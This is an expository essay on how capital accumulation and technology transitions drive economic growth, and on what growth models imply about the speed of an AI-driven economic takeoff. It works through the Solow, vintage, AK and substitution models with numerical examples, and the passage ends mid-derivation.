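# Capital Accumulation, Technological Transitions and the Speed of AI Takeoff

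## Capital, technology and what is meant by takeoff

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Growth theory explains this rise in two ways. An economy can accumulate capital, which gives its workers more machines, buildings and roads to work with, and it can improve its technology, which lets it produce more with the workers and machines it already has. Sometimes a new technology also changes the mix of inputs that production needs, as in the move from land and muscle to coal and machines. Economists call this a technology transition.

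Artificial intelligence bears on both causes, because a machine that could do a person's work would be capital that functions as labour. Some economists and AI researchers think such machines could raise the growth rate of the world economy to many times its present level, which they call a takeoff. This would be a sharp break with the past. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) shows that US output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, growing by an average of around 2% a year, with little variation outside the Great Depression.

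Output (Y) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year, adjusted for inflation. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. The capital stock (K) consists of the machines, buildings, infrastructure and computers in use at a given time. Depreciation is the part of that stock that wears out or goes out of date each year. Saving is the part of output that people do not consume. In the simplest models all saving goes into new capital, so the capital stock grows whenever saving exceeds depreciation. The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. In the United States it averaged 34.2% between 1948 and 2000 and had risen to 38.7% by 2012, according to the official figures that Jones used. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined inputs, and it rises when the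 same workers and machines produce more.

### The Solow model

In the 1940s the leading theory of growth, due to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that each unit of output needed a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour. One consequence was a simple recipe for a poor country with workers to spare: double the saving rate and growth doubles too. The American economist Robert Solow (1987), in *Growth Theory and After*, his Nobel lecture, recalled that the recipe had sounded implausible to him, though he could no longer say exactly why. His answer came in 1956. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, kept most of the Harrod-Domar assumptions but let producers vary the proportions of capital and labour. In the form that textbooks now use, the model has two equations:

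Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

change in K per year = sY − δK

Here L is labour, A is TFP, s is the fraction of output saved and δ is the fraction of the capital stock that depreciates each year. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If markets pay for capital and labour according to what an extra unit of each adds to output, α equals the capital share. (Solow himself measured output after depreciation, so in his version a growing workforce, among whom the machines have to go round, does the job that δ does here.)

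The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. With α at 0.35, doubling capital alone raises output by only 27%, and each further doubling raises it by another 27%. Tom Davidson (2021) explains these diminishing returns in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If machines are added while the number of workers and the level of technology stay the same, eventually all the workers are fully occupied and another machine adds very little.

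An example shows how this affects growth. If A and L are 1, α is 0.35, s is 0.25 and δ is 0.05, an economy that starts with one unit of capital has an output of 1. It saves 0.25 and loses 0.05 to wear, so its capital grows by 0.20, or 20% a year. Output grows at 0.35 times that rate, or 7%. The table follows the same economy as its capital builds up, giving the continuous growth rate at each level of capital.

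| Capital | Output | Saving | Depreciation | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% | 7% |
| 4 | 1.62 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 11.9 | 2.38 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |

Depreciation rises in proportion to capital, but saving rises only in proportion to output, which grows more slowly than capital. Growth stops when all saving goes to replacing worn-out capital. Setting sY equal to δK and solving for K shows that this happens when capital reaches (s/δ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 5^(1/0.65), or about 11.9.

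Saving more delays the halt in growth but doesn't prevent it. If this economy saved half its output instead of a quarter, capital would settle near 34.6 and output near 3.46, about 45% higher than before, and growth would again be zero. Solow stressed in his lecture that a country that permanently raises its saving rate will grow faster for a while and end up richer, but that its permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress. A growing workforce makes total output grow at the same rate as the workforce, but leaves output per worker unchanged.

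In the Solow model, capital keeps growing as long as technology improves, because rising TFP raises output and therefore saving. Suppose TFP, A, grows by 1.3% a year. In the long run, output per worker and capital per worker both grow at 1.3% divided by (1 − α), which is 2% a year. (Because of an algebra slip, the 1956 article gives output a lower long-run growth rate than capital in this case. If an economy saves a fixed fraction of output, its capital can grow at a steady rate only if output grows at the same rate.)

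### Growth accounting

Growth accounting uses the same production function to divide past growth among its sources. The growth of output per worker equals the growth of TFP plus α times the growth of capital per worker. Statistical offices can measure output, capital and labour, and capital's share of income provides an estimate of α, so TFP growth is the remainder.

If output per worker and capital per worker both grow at 2% a year and α is 0.35, capital contributes 0.35 × 2, or 0.7 percentage points, and TFP contributes the other 1.3. Capital accounts for only about a third of the growth, even though it grows as fast as output, because 1% more capital yields 0.35% more output.

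Jones prefers a version that gives capital even less credit. Part of the growth of capital is itself a result of rising TFP, as in the Solow model. This version attributes that part to TFP by rearranging the production function to use the ratio of capital to output instead of capital per worker. In the example the ratio is constant, so it contributes nothing and TFP gets all 2 points. Both versions are arithmetically sound, but they differ in how they attribute the 0.7 points that came through extra machines. The capital-output version attributes them to technology because the machines would have stopped accumulating without better technology.

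This choice matters a good deal for real economies, because capital and output tend to grow together. Jones and Romer (2010) list a stable ratio of capital to output, and stable shares of income for capital and labour, among the regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor set out in 1961. In the United States, output per hour in private business grew by 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. Jones attributes 0.1 percentage points of this to the capital-output ratio, 0.3 to a better-educated and otherwise changed workforce, and 2.0, or 80%, to TFP. The older method, which counts all growth in capital as capital's own contribution, also attributes only a small part of growth to capital. In 1957 Solow found that output per hour in the United States had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that greater capital per worker explained only about an eighth of the rise, which he later admitted was less than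 he had expected.

Solow himself took such figures as pointing only to "a qualitative truth" and perhaps to orders of magnitude, since they rest on the assumptions that market prices roughly reflect what each input adds to output and that a whole economy behaves like one production function. TFP is also a remainder, so it includes much that nobody would call technology. For example, white men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2008. Starting from this change, a calculation that Jones co-authored and cites attributes 15 to 20% of the growth in output per worker over that period to a better matching of people to jobs. This gain counts as productivity growth, although it needed no invention. Capital and technology are also hard to separate, because much new technology comes into use only inside new machines.

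For AI, the more serious limit is the weight on capital. A weight of about a third reflects what machines could do, and what they still needed people for, in the decades the accounts cover. If AI changed that, the old weight would be a poor guide to how much output further capital accumulation could add.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Discussions of takeoff use both growth rates and doubling times, and at high rates the difference between annual and continuous growth matters. An annual rate of 30% multiplies output by 1.3 over a year, while a continuous rate of 30% compounds at every instant and multiplies output by about 1.35. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) for an annual rate g, and ln 2 / g for a continuous one.

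| Growth rate | Doubling time, annual rate | Doubling time, continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 34.7 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 6.9 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 8.3 months |

World output has been growing at about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

### Capability takeoff and economic takeoff

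The word takeoff began as a description of AI systems and their influence, and many writers still use it that way. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, notes that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are usually vague. Davidson made them more definite in a later piece, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could automate all of them, and estimated about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years. For the same transition in AI research tasks alone, which he expects AI to automate earlier, he put the chance at about 30%. Both estimates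 concern what AI systems could do rather than economic output.

An economic takeoff is a rapid rise in the growth rate of output caused by AI. It need not coincide with a capability takeoff, because firms have to adopt the systems, build the equipment and find the materials, and because some kinds of work may take longer to automate than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three stages: an explosion in AI's cognitive abilities, then one in technology, then an industrial explosion in physical production. They think the first would probably lead to the others, but expect progress to be less explosive in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

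The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known yardstick for the speed of an economic takeoff in February 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. The four-year doubling has to be complete by then because, as long as output is rising, the four years that end with a one-year doubling contain at least a doubling, so a looser test would label every takeoff slow. Even a slow takeoff would be rapid by current standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano said that he expected a slow takeoff and that the disagreement was mostly about the period before very powerful AI arrives. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then.

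His yardstick measures only output, so it can classify a takeoff as fast even when technical progress is steady. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely affects total output. If it begins at 0.1% of output and triples every year while the rest grows by 3%, the first four-year doubling of total output ends after about 6.2 years and the first one-year doubling begins at about 6.4, so the takeoff is narrowly classed as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year instead, a one-year doubling is under way by year 4.6, about four months before any four-year doubling is complete, and the takeoff counts as fast, although the AI part's growth rate is constant in both cases.

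Davidson's 2021 report defines growth as explosive if gross world product rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. This threshold falls between Christiano's two markers, so an economy could pass through a slow takeoff by Christiano's test and be growing explosively by Davidson's before its first one-year doubling. Explosive growth also differs from a finite-time singularity, in which a model's output rises beyond every limit by a particular date, because an economy could grow at 31% a year indefinitely without reaching a singularity.

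On the standard model, capital accumulation could not sustain growth of that kind. The economy in the example above grew by 7% at first, when it had very little capital, and then slowed until growth stopped. But this result depends on how fast the returns to capital fall, and Solow included an exception in the 1956 article. If production is possible with capital alone, each extra unit of capital may add less than the one before but never less than some minimum amount. An economy that saves enough can then keep raising its capital per worker without limit, even if technology does not improve. In the example, an extra unit of capital added only 0.07 to yearly output by the time growth stopped. The minimum would have to be above 0.2 for the saving from that output to exceed the unit's own depreciation. The extreme case is an AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital.

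For Solow, this was one of several illustrations of what the mathematics allowed. AI makes it a practical possibility, because capital that can do people's work doesn't need people to operate it. Davidson found that a wide range of growth models designed to explain the steady growth of recent times typically predict explosive growth once they include capital that substitutes very effectively for labour. More capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. The question is whether AI could change what capital does enough, and soon enough, for accumulation to drive a takeoff, rather than have a diminishing effect on growth as it does in the standard model.

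## Theory: how accumulated capital carries an economy from one technology to the next

In the Solow model, technology improves at a rate that doesn't depend on investment, and each improvement makes all machines more productive, including old ones. Solow himself found this hard to reconcile with ordinary observation, because many innovations, perhaps most, have no effect until somebody builds them into new machines. In a 1960 passage quoted in *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001), he compared the kind of progress the model assumes to time-and-motion study, which rearranges the work without changing the equipment.

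If that is right, accumulation may do more for growth than the standard model implies. It might produce better technology as a by-product, or make an existing technology worth adopting. Economists have modelled both possibilities, and their models differ a good deal in how large a role accumulation plays.

### Learning by investing

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, explained productivity by what people learn from solving problems that come up in production, rather than by the passage of time. He wrote that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance", and they give a government nothing to act on. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, explains that people need new problems to keep learning because they soon learn little more from repeating the same job. Arrow therefore measured experience by cumulative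 gross investment, meaning all the machines the economy has ever built. Each new machine changes the conditions in which people work, and so gives them something new to learn from.

In his model, every machine has a serial number, G, equal to the total built up to that point. All machines can produce the same output, but the crew each one needs is proportional to G^(−λ), where λ measures the strength of learning. If λ is 0.3, doubling cumulative investment cuts the crew needed on the newest machines by 19%, but machines already in place never improve.

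In this model, productivity rises gradually with each additional machine, and nothing triggers a transition. In the long run, output grows at n/(1 − λ), where n is the growth rate of the workforce. If the workforce grows by 1% a year and λ is 0.3, output grows by 1.43% a year, or 0.43% per worker. If the workforce stays constant, growth slows toward zero because each doubling of cumulative investment takes longer than the one before.

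A simpler textbook version makes the productivity of labour proportional to K^λ, with the capital stock standing in for cumulative investment. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on Learning by Doing and Learning by Investing*, treats the cases of λ below 1 and λ equal to 1 separately. In the example economy from the previous section, output becomes K^(0.35 + 0.65λ). With λ at 0.3 the exponent is 0.545, so doubling capital raises output by 46% instead of 27%. Growth lasts longer but still stops, with capital levelling off at 34.4 units instead of 11.9. With λ at 1 the exponent is also 1, which gives an AK economy even though people still operate all the machines. This requires very strong learning, since the labour needed for each unit of output would have to halve with every doubling of capital.

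One of Arrow's own examples fits poorly with his use of investment to measure experience. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per hour rose by about 2% a year for some fifteen years without new investment. The workers evidently learned from producing iron with the equipment they had, and a model driven by investment leaves out this learning.

Solow returned to Arrow's idea in a later book, *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, and added random innovations. In his model, learning lowers labour requirements fairly smoothly, in step with gross investment, while each separate innovation lowers them abruptly. Any sudden change therefore depends on when an innovation arrives.

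### New methods in new machines

Vintage models, which sort capital by its date of manufacture, share Arrow's premise that new methods arrive only in new machines. The early ones leave the source of the improvement unexplained. Greenwood and Jovanovic set out the version that Solow published in 1960, which changes one term in the equation for capital:

change in K per year = q·sY − δK

Here q is the quality of newly made machines, so a unit of saving buys q units of effective capital. A rise in q does not improve existing machines, so an economy that has stopped investing gains nothing from it.

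Suppose the example economy is at rest with 11.9 units of capital when q suddenly doubles. Output doesn't change immediately, but the same saving now buys twice as much effective capital, so capital begins to grow at 5% a year and output at 1.75%. Growth then fades as the economy approaches a new resting point, where output is 45% higher than before. A single improvement in machines therefore raises growth only temporarily, and lasting growth requires q to keep rising.

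In the United States, q did keep rising. Greenwood and Jovanovic infer it from the price of new equipment relative to consumer goods, which fell by about 4% a year over the postwar period. If all capital had improved at that rate and α were 0.35, this alone would have raised output per worker by about 2.2% a year. The actual contribution must have been smaller, because equipment is only part of the capital stock.

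In these models, a transition starts when a better machine arrives, and gross investment determines how quickly the economy completes it. If the capital stock is constant and 5% of it is replaced each year, new machines make up half the stock after 14 years and 90% after 46. If the stock also grows by 20% a year, they reach half in under three years.

Economists disagreed in the 1960s about how much embodiment mattered. Edward Denison, a specialist in growth accounting, argued in 1964 that it hardly mattered for policy, because making the capital stock a year younger on average would raise output very little. *Vintage Capital*, an article in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, traces the revival of the subject to Robert Gordon's 1990 work on durable goods prices. Denison's argument holds for a small change in the age of machines when progress is slow and steady. It is weaker when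 new machines are much more productive than old ones, and Greenwood and Jovanovic note that the best plants in an industry can be two or three times as productive as the average one.

Machines are also only part of the cost. A society pays for an invention once, but every user has to pay to install it and learn how to use it. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite an estimate by Jovanovic that in the United States these implementation costs exceed research costs by about 20 to 1. They use implementation costs to explain why measured productivity growth slowed after 1973, just as computers were spreading. In the basic vintage model, the slowdown looks worse because computers count as a large increase in capital, which leaves less growth to attribute to TFP. Greenwood and Jovanovic therefore have to assume that the new technologies spread slowly and were hard to learn. This is plausible, but they chose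 the assumption to fit the slowdown. If it is correct, a transition can depress measured productivity for years before raising it.

### Wages and mechanisation

Firms may not want to buy better machines even when they exist. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) studied innovations that save labour but need more capital, and found that firms adopt them only in countries where productivity is already high.

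Firms mechanise a task only when the machine costs no more than the labour it replaces. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, write this condition as Rk ≤ w, where k is the capital needed to do one person's work, R is the cost of using a unit of capital for one period and w is the wage. With interest at 5% and depreciation at 10%, a $200,000 machine that does one person's work costs about $30,000 a year. An employer who pays workers $45,000 a year will buy it but one who pays $10,000 will not, even though both know about the machine and could order it.

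In this model, capital accumulation can itself set off a transition. More capital per worker raises wages, and once wages pass the cost of the next machine, firms mechanise another task. Workers in the remaining tasks then have more capital to work with, which raises wages again and makes further machines worth buying. This feedback also widens the gap between countries, because highly productive countries adopt the machines and pull further ahead. Zeira's later paper, *Machines as Engines of Growth*, found that growth takes off only in economies that are already productive enough, and that monopoly power can stifle growth by holding wages down.

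Mechanisation also makes returns to capital diminish more slowly. As machines take over more tasks, capital's share of income rises, and each further addition to capital is worth more than it would have been under the old division of work. In Zeira's original model, labour's share of income falls to zero in the long run, and TFP as growth accountants measure it does not grow at all. Nakamura and Zeira point out that the historical record contradicts these results.

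They address this by letting new tasks for people keep appearing. Mechanisation can stall when machines take over tasks faster than new ones appear, because workers crowd into the remaining tasks, each of them adds less there, and wages are too low to make the next machine profitable. In their model, mechanisation can continue indefinitely only if new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones. They also assume that labour's share of income never falls to zero, because it has stayed fairly close to two-thirds for a long time. That assumption suits past mechanisation, but it rules out AI that could do every task more cheaply than a person.

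### From land to capital

The largest transition that economists have modelled in this way is the one out of farming. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, a paper that appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2002, describe an economy that can make the same good by two methods. With L for labour and T for land, these are:

old method: Y = A_old·K^0.1·L^0.6·T^0.3

new method: Y = A_new·K^0.4·L^0.6

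The exponents are rough. Hansen and Prescott had no good data on income shares for the early period, so they set labour's exponent to 0.6 in both methods.

Living standards stay flat while only the old method is in use. Land is fixed, so adding capital and labour together brings diminishing returns, and population grows whenever people become better off. Each improvement in technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the old standard of living. Population and capital both grow by about 0.3% a year, so capital per worker stays the same.

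Firms begin to use the new method when A_new exceeds (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6, where w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital. This expression is the cost of making a unit of output by the new method if A_new were 1, at the old economy's wage and capital cost. Both are constant before the transition, so the threshold is too. If A_new grows at a steady rate, however slow, it will eventually cross the threshold, which is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable. In their main calculation, A_new grows by about 1.2% a year for reasons outside the model.

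Capital accumulation also affects the threshold. When w and r are derived from the old method, the threshold is proportional to A_old × K^(−0.3). Progress in the old method raises it, because firms have less reason to leave a method that is improving. More capital lowers it, because capital becomes cheaper and the new method uses a lot of it. Before the transition, the two effects cancel exactly. If the capital stock were permanently twice as large as usual, the threshold would be 19% lower and the transition would happen about 17 years sooner.

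Both methods then operate while capital and labour move from the old one to the new one. Hansen and Prescott simulate the economy in 35-year periods, and after three periods less than 1% of capital and labour remains in the old method. Growth in output per worker rises from zero towards about 2% a year over several generations. No parameter changes at the moment of transition. The old method never disappears entirely, because land has no other use in the model and is always worth farming.

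Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, later ran the model on English data in 25-year periods. In the first period of the transition, 31% of capital but only 12% of labour moved to the new method. The new method used more than 95% of capital by 1870 and more than 95% of labour by 1895. Hansen et al. set the new method's productivity so that the transition would begin in 1745, and assumed how fast it improved after that, so the simulation gives no independent evidence about when an industrial revolution should happen or how quickly. It does show that a complete change of technology can be gradual and take well over a century.

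### An illustration with two methods

A much simpler economy shows when a change of method makes growth rise suddenly and when it doesn't. The old method produces K^0.35, as before. The new one produces bK, so it needs no labour and has no diminishing returns. Both are available from the start, and the economy again saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. These numbers are only illustrative.

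If the whole economy must switch at once, it switches when the new method would produce more in total, which happens when capital passes b^(−1/0.65). With b at 0.3, that is about 6.4 units, and an economy that begins with one unit gets there in 27 years. Both methods yield the same output at the switch, so saving is the same and capital grows by 2.5% a year just before and just after it. But output growth jumps from about 0.9% to 2.5%, because an extra unit of capital adds 0.105 to yearly output just before the switch and 0.3 just after.

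With b at 0.15, the economy would switch to the new method at about 18.5 units of capital. Under the old method, capital stops growing at 11.9 units, so the switch never happens. In general, the economy switches only if b is greater than δ/s, which is 0.2 here. Lasting growth requires the same condition.

The jump disappears if the two methods can run side by side. Owners of capital then put each unit where it adds most to output. They use the old method until an extra unit there adds no more than b, then put any further capital into the new one. With b at 0.3, they reach this point at only 1.27 units of capital, and from then on total output is 0.71 + 0.3K. The table compares output growth in the two cases.

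| Capital | Share of capital in new method, side by side | Output growth, side by side | Output growth, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 1.27 | 0 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 58% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| 6.4 | 80% | 3.8% | 0.9% before, 2.5% after |
| 12 | 89% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 95% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

When the methods operate side by side, growth declines smoothly towards 2.5% and never rises. Without the new method, it would decline to zero. The change is gradual but not slow, since the new method goes from nothing to 58% of all capital in less than eight years. In the all-at-once economy, people have to keep investing in a method with poor returns until the better one can replace it entirely, and the jump at 6.4 units happens because that delay ends.

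Running the methods side by side also changes the outcome when b is 0.15. Capital begins to enter the new method at 3.7 units, well before the old resting point. The new method is not productive enough to sustain growth, but output settles at 4.1 instead of 2.4.

So the step in this example comes from indivisibility, and accumulation alone would not produce one. Some real technologies are partly indivisible. A short stretch of railway is of little use until it connects two places, and an electric motor needs a power station. But an economy contains many such projects, and they become worthwhile at different times, so total output should change more smoothly than the output of any one project.

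History may still look as though it falls into distinct phases, even if the underlying changes are continuous. One informal model, which its author described in an online discussion about AI and growth, illustrates this with four continuously changing variables: science, technology, population and capital. Growth accelerates until around 1700 and then becomes steady. It is then faster for a short period, when population growth slows and people consume less of what they produce, and slower for a long one, because slower population growth means less new science. Growth accelerates again if AI replaces human researchers, since capital can then do the work for which people had been scarce. Several of these phases begin when a different input becomes the scarcest. The model is weak evidence about the past, and its author came to doubt it because the timing of the phases did not seem to match the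 historical record.

### Late inventions and old machines

The two-method example assumes that the new method is available from the beginning, so capital can move into it as soon as doing so is profitable. If someone invents the method later, output and growth can jump suddenly even though capital is perfectly divisible. Suppose the economy has stopped growing at 11.9 units of capital when a new method with b = 0.3 appears. If existing capital can move freely between the methods, output immediately rises by 80%, from 2.38 to 4.27, and growth rises from zero to 3.3%.

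Most capital can't move in this way, because a loom can't be turned into a computer. If only new investment can go into the new method, output stays at 2.38 on the day of the invention, but its growth rate jumps from zero to about 5.8% and then declines towards 2.5%. The old machines stay in use and take 45 years to wear down to 1.27 units, the amount worth maintaining. Owners would scrap them sooner only if the old machines used workers, land or electricity that the new ones needed.

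Accumulating capital does not guarantee that a new technology will have been invented by the time the old one reaches its limits. Young (1993) treats learning by doing as the exploration of existing technologies, each with limited potential. Experience lowers costs until that potential is used up, and further progress then depends on research. Research is profitable only if later experience makes the new product cheap enough to sell. This argument is theoretical, but it shows a gap in any account that relies on investment alone, because a country could learn everything about building steam engines without inventing an electric motor.

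### Does investment cause the learning?

Arrow's model also assumes that investment causes learning, but the two could rise together for other reasons. The closest evidence comes from experience curves, which plot the cost of a product against the total number made. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of a plane falls as a power of cumulative production. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it by almost half. Later studies found similar curves for many products, and governments have used them to justify subsidies for new industries.

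An experience curve does not show that production lowers costs. Lower costs also lead people to buy more, which raises production, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) point out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* Costs may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as advances in other industries. Researchers can try to allow for these by adding a time trend, but production in most industries grows exponentially, so cumulative production does too, and its logarithm is close to a straight line in time. Statistical methods therefore cannot separate the effect of experience from the time trend.

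The Second World War offers a way round this problem, because the fighting determined how many weapons the United States ordered, largely regardless of their cost. Production rose sharply and then fell, which makes it possible to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data for more than 500 military products. For example, monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work needed for each car kept falling. Across their data, they attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend unrelated to experience.

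In that result, experience stands for anything that builds up as a factory produces more, including research and new equipment. Earlier work on the same war suggests that equipment mattered a great deal. A 1965 study credited the rapid gains in building Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war, to learning by workers and managers. In 2001 Peter Thompson used better data on the shipyards' capital and concluded that additional equipment accounted for most of the gain in labour productivity. A study of the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, and it rejected cumulative production as the cause of the gains. Lafond and colleagues report that the B-17 result does not hold across their larger set of products.

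Thompson's finding leaves investment as a cause of the gains, but in the ordinary way, by giving each worker more capital, which has diminishing returns. Another study that Lafond and colleagues review, by Byong-Hyong Bahk and Michael Gort, favours the vintage models. Bahk and Gort examined individual plants and found that the effect of time vanished or even reversed once they accounted for the age of the machinery. The apparent industry-wide learning seems to have come largely from new machines.

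If a raw experience curve gave a λ of 0.3 but only half of the effect was causal, the example economy in the textbook version of Arrow's model would settle at an output of 3.7 instead of 6.9. With no learning, it would settle at 2.4. This calculation is rough because the wartime data track particular products over a few years, while Arrow's λ describes a whole economy over decades. The effect of experience on costs also varied widely between products, and for some it was small. A large increase in investment could therefore lower some costs quickly and leave others nearly unchanged.

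## Theory: what happens when capital can replace labour

In nearly all the models so far, people still have to operate the machines, so growth from accumulating capital fades as capital outgrows the workforce. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer make that growth fade.

### An economy of machines

In an AK economy, each unit of capital produces A units of output a year by itself, so that Y = AK. (Here A is output per unit of capital, whereas in the Solow model it was TFP.) The equation for capital becomes:

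change in K per year = sAK − δK

Dividing by K gives capital a growth rate of sA − δ. Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate. Because this rate does not depend on K, it stays constant as capital accumulates.

At the earlier rates of saving and depreciation, an A of 0.3 gives 2.5% growth a year, as it did for the new method in the two-method example. An A of 1 gives 20%, and 1.4 gives 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the US capital stock in 2019 at about $70 trillion and output at about $20 trillion, or 0.29 units of output per unit of capital. An AK economy with that ratio would grow by only 2.1% a year. An economy could therefore run entirely on machines and grow for ever without a takeoff. Whether it grew faster would depend on how fast machines can physically reproduce themselves.

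Growth accelerates if A rises. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, interprets A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A starts at 0.3 and rises by 2% a year, output grows by 4.5% a year at first, 12% after 35 years and 27% after 70. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output is finite on every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity. Trammell and Korinek show that, on standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, any fall in saving as people get richer is too slow to stop the acceleration.

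### When machines are imperfect substitutes

Between the Solow model and the AK economy lie cases in which machines replace labour only to some extent. Economists describe them with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a reflects the importance of capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into the Solow model's production function, with a as the exponent on capital.

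If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a·K^ρ shrinks towards zero as capital grows, and output approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ)·L. If σ is above 1, output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below a floor of a^(1/ρ). This floor corresponds to A in the AK economy, so growth continues only if s times the floor exceeds δ. This is the exception that Solow noted in 1956.

The table gives results for one worker, with a = 0.35, s = 0.25 and δ = 0.05. All five economies start with one unit of capital and 7% growth.

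| σ | Limit as capital grows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Output cannot exceed 1.54 | Output settles at 1.43 |
| 1 | Output per unit of capital falls towards zero | Output settles at 2.38 |
| 2 | Output per unit of capital falls towards 0.12 | Output settles at 8.9 |
| 5 | Output per unit of capital falls towards 0.27 | Growth slows towards 1.7% a year |
| Infinite | Output per unit of capital falls towards 0.35 | Growth slows towards 3.75% a year |

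In this example, growth stops even at σ = 2, well into the range where economists call capital and labour substitutes. σ has to exceed about 2.9 for growth to last, or about 1.8 if the economy saves half its output.

These figures assume that one unit of capital produces one unit of output a year when capital's share of income is 35%. If it produced only 0.29 units at that point, as in the United States, the floor for σ = 5 would be 0.08 and growth would stop. Growth would stop even with perfect substitution, because the floor would be 0.10, and the economy would save only 0.025 a year for each unit of capital while 0.05 wore out. So for growth to continue, AI has to make machines much more productive for what they cost, as well as interchangeable with workers.

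Capital and labour are not currently close substitutes. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of US studies that puts σ between 0.45 and 0.87, and Trammell and Korinek also conclude that it is no higher than 1. But these estimates reflect the machines that existed when researchers collected the data, and the question is whether AI will raise σ.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in a 2021 article, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* In one of his scenarios, capital becomes a substitute for labour while its productivity keeps rising, and growth accelerates. If that process had begun, we would expect growth and the capital share to be rising, and information technology's share of the capital stock to be rising rapidly. Trammell and Korinek report that the data showed none of these, apart from modest increases in the capital share that have other likely explanations.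 One of the two has since extended the analysis to 2025 and reached the same conclusion. Such tests could detect a gradual approach to a singularity through ordinary production. They are much less useful for detecting a takeoff that begins in research, because automated research might have little effect on national output until shortly before growth rose.

Production of machines might also be fully automated before production of other goods. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which capital can reproduce itself without labour but consumer goods still need workers. If capital grew by 20% a year and had an exponent of 0.35 in consumer goods production, output of consumer goods would grow by 7% a year and labour would keep its share of income. Growth with a constant labour share requires σ to be exactly 1 in consumer goods. With σ below 1, output of consumer goods would again be capped,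 however many machines the economy built.

### The ideas loop

An AK economy with a fixed A grows at a constant rate. Growth speeds up if accumulation itself raises productivity, for example through learning by investing. In the textbook version of Arrow's model, learning improves only labour. A factor-neutral form is more useful here because it still works when there is no labour left to improve. If TFP equals K^γ and the workforce is fixed at 1, output is K^α × K^γ, or K^(α+γ).

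Suppose γ, the strength of learning, is 0.3. With α at 0.35, the exponent is 0.65, so returns still diminish and growth stops when capital reaches about 99 units. If machines do all the work, α rises to 1 and the exponent to 1.3. Learning is as strong as before, but each addition to capital now raises output more than proportionally, and growth accelerates until it reaches a finite-time singularity.

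The date follows from the equation for capital. Leaving out depreciation and writing m for the exponent α + γ:

change in K per year = s·K^m

It follows that K^−(m−1) falls by the same amount, (m − 1)s, every year. When it reaches zero, K is infinite. If capital starts at K₀, this happens after

T = 1 / [(m − 1)·s·K₀^(m−1)] years

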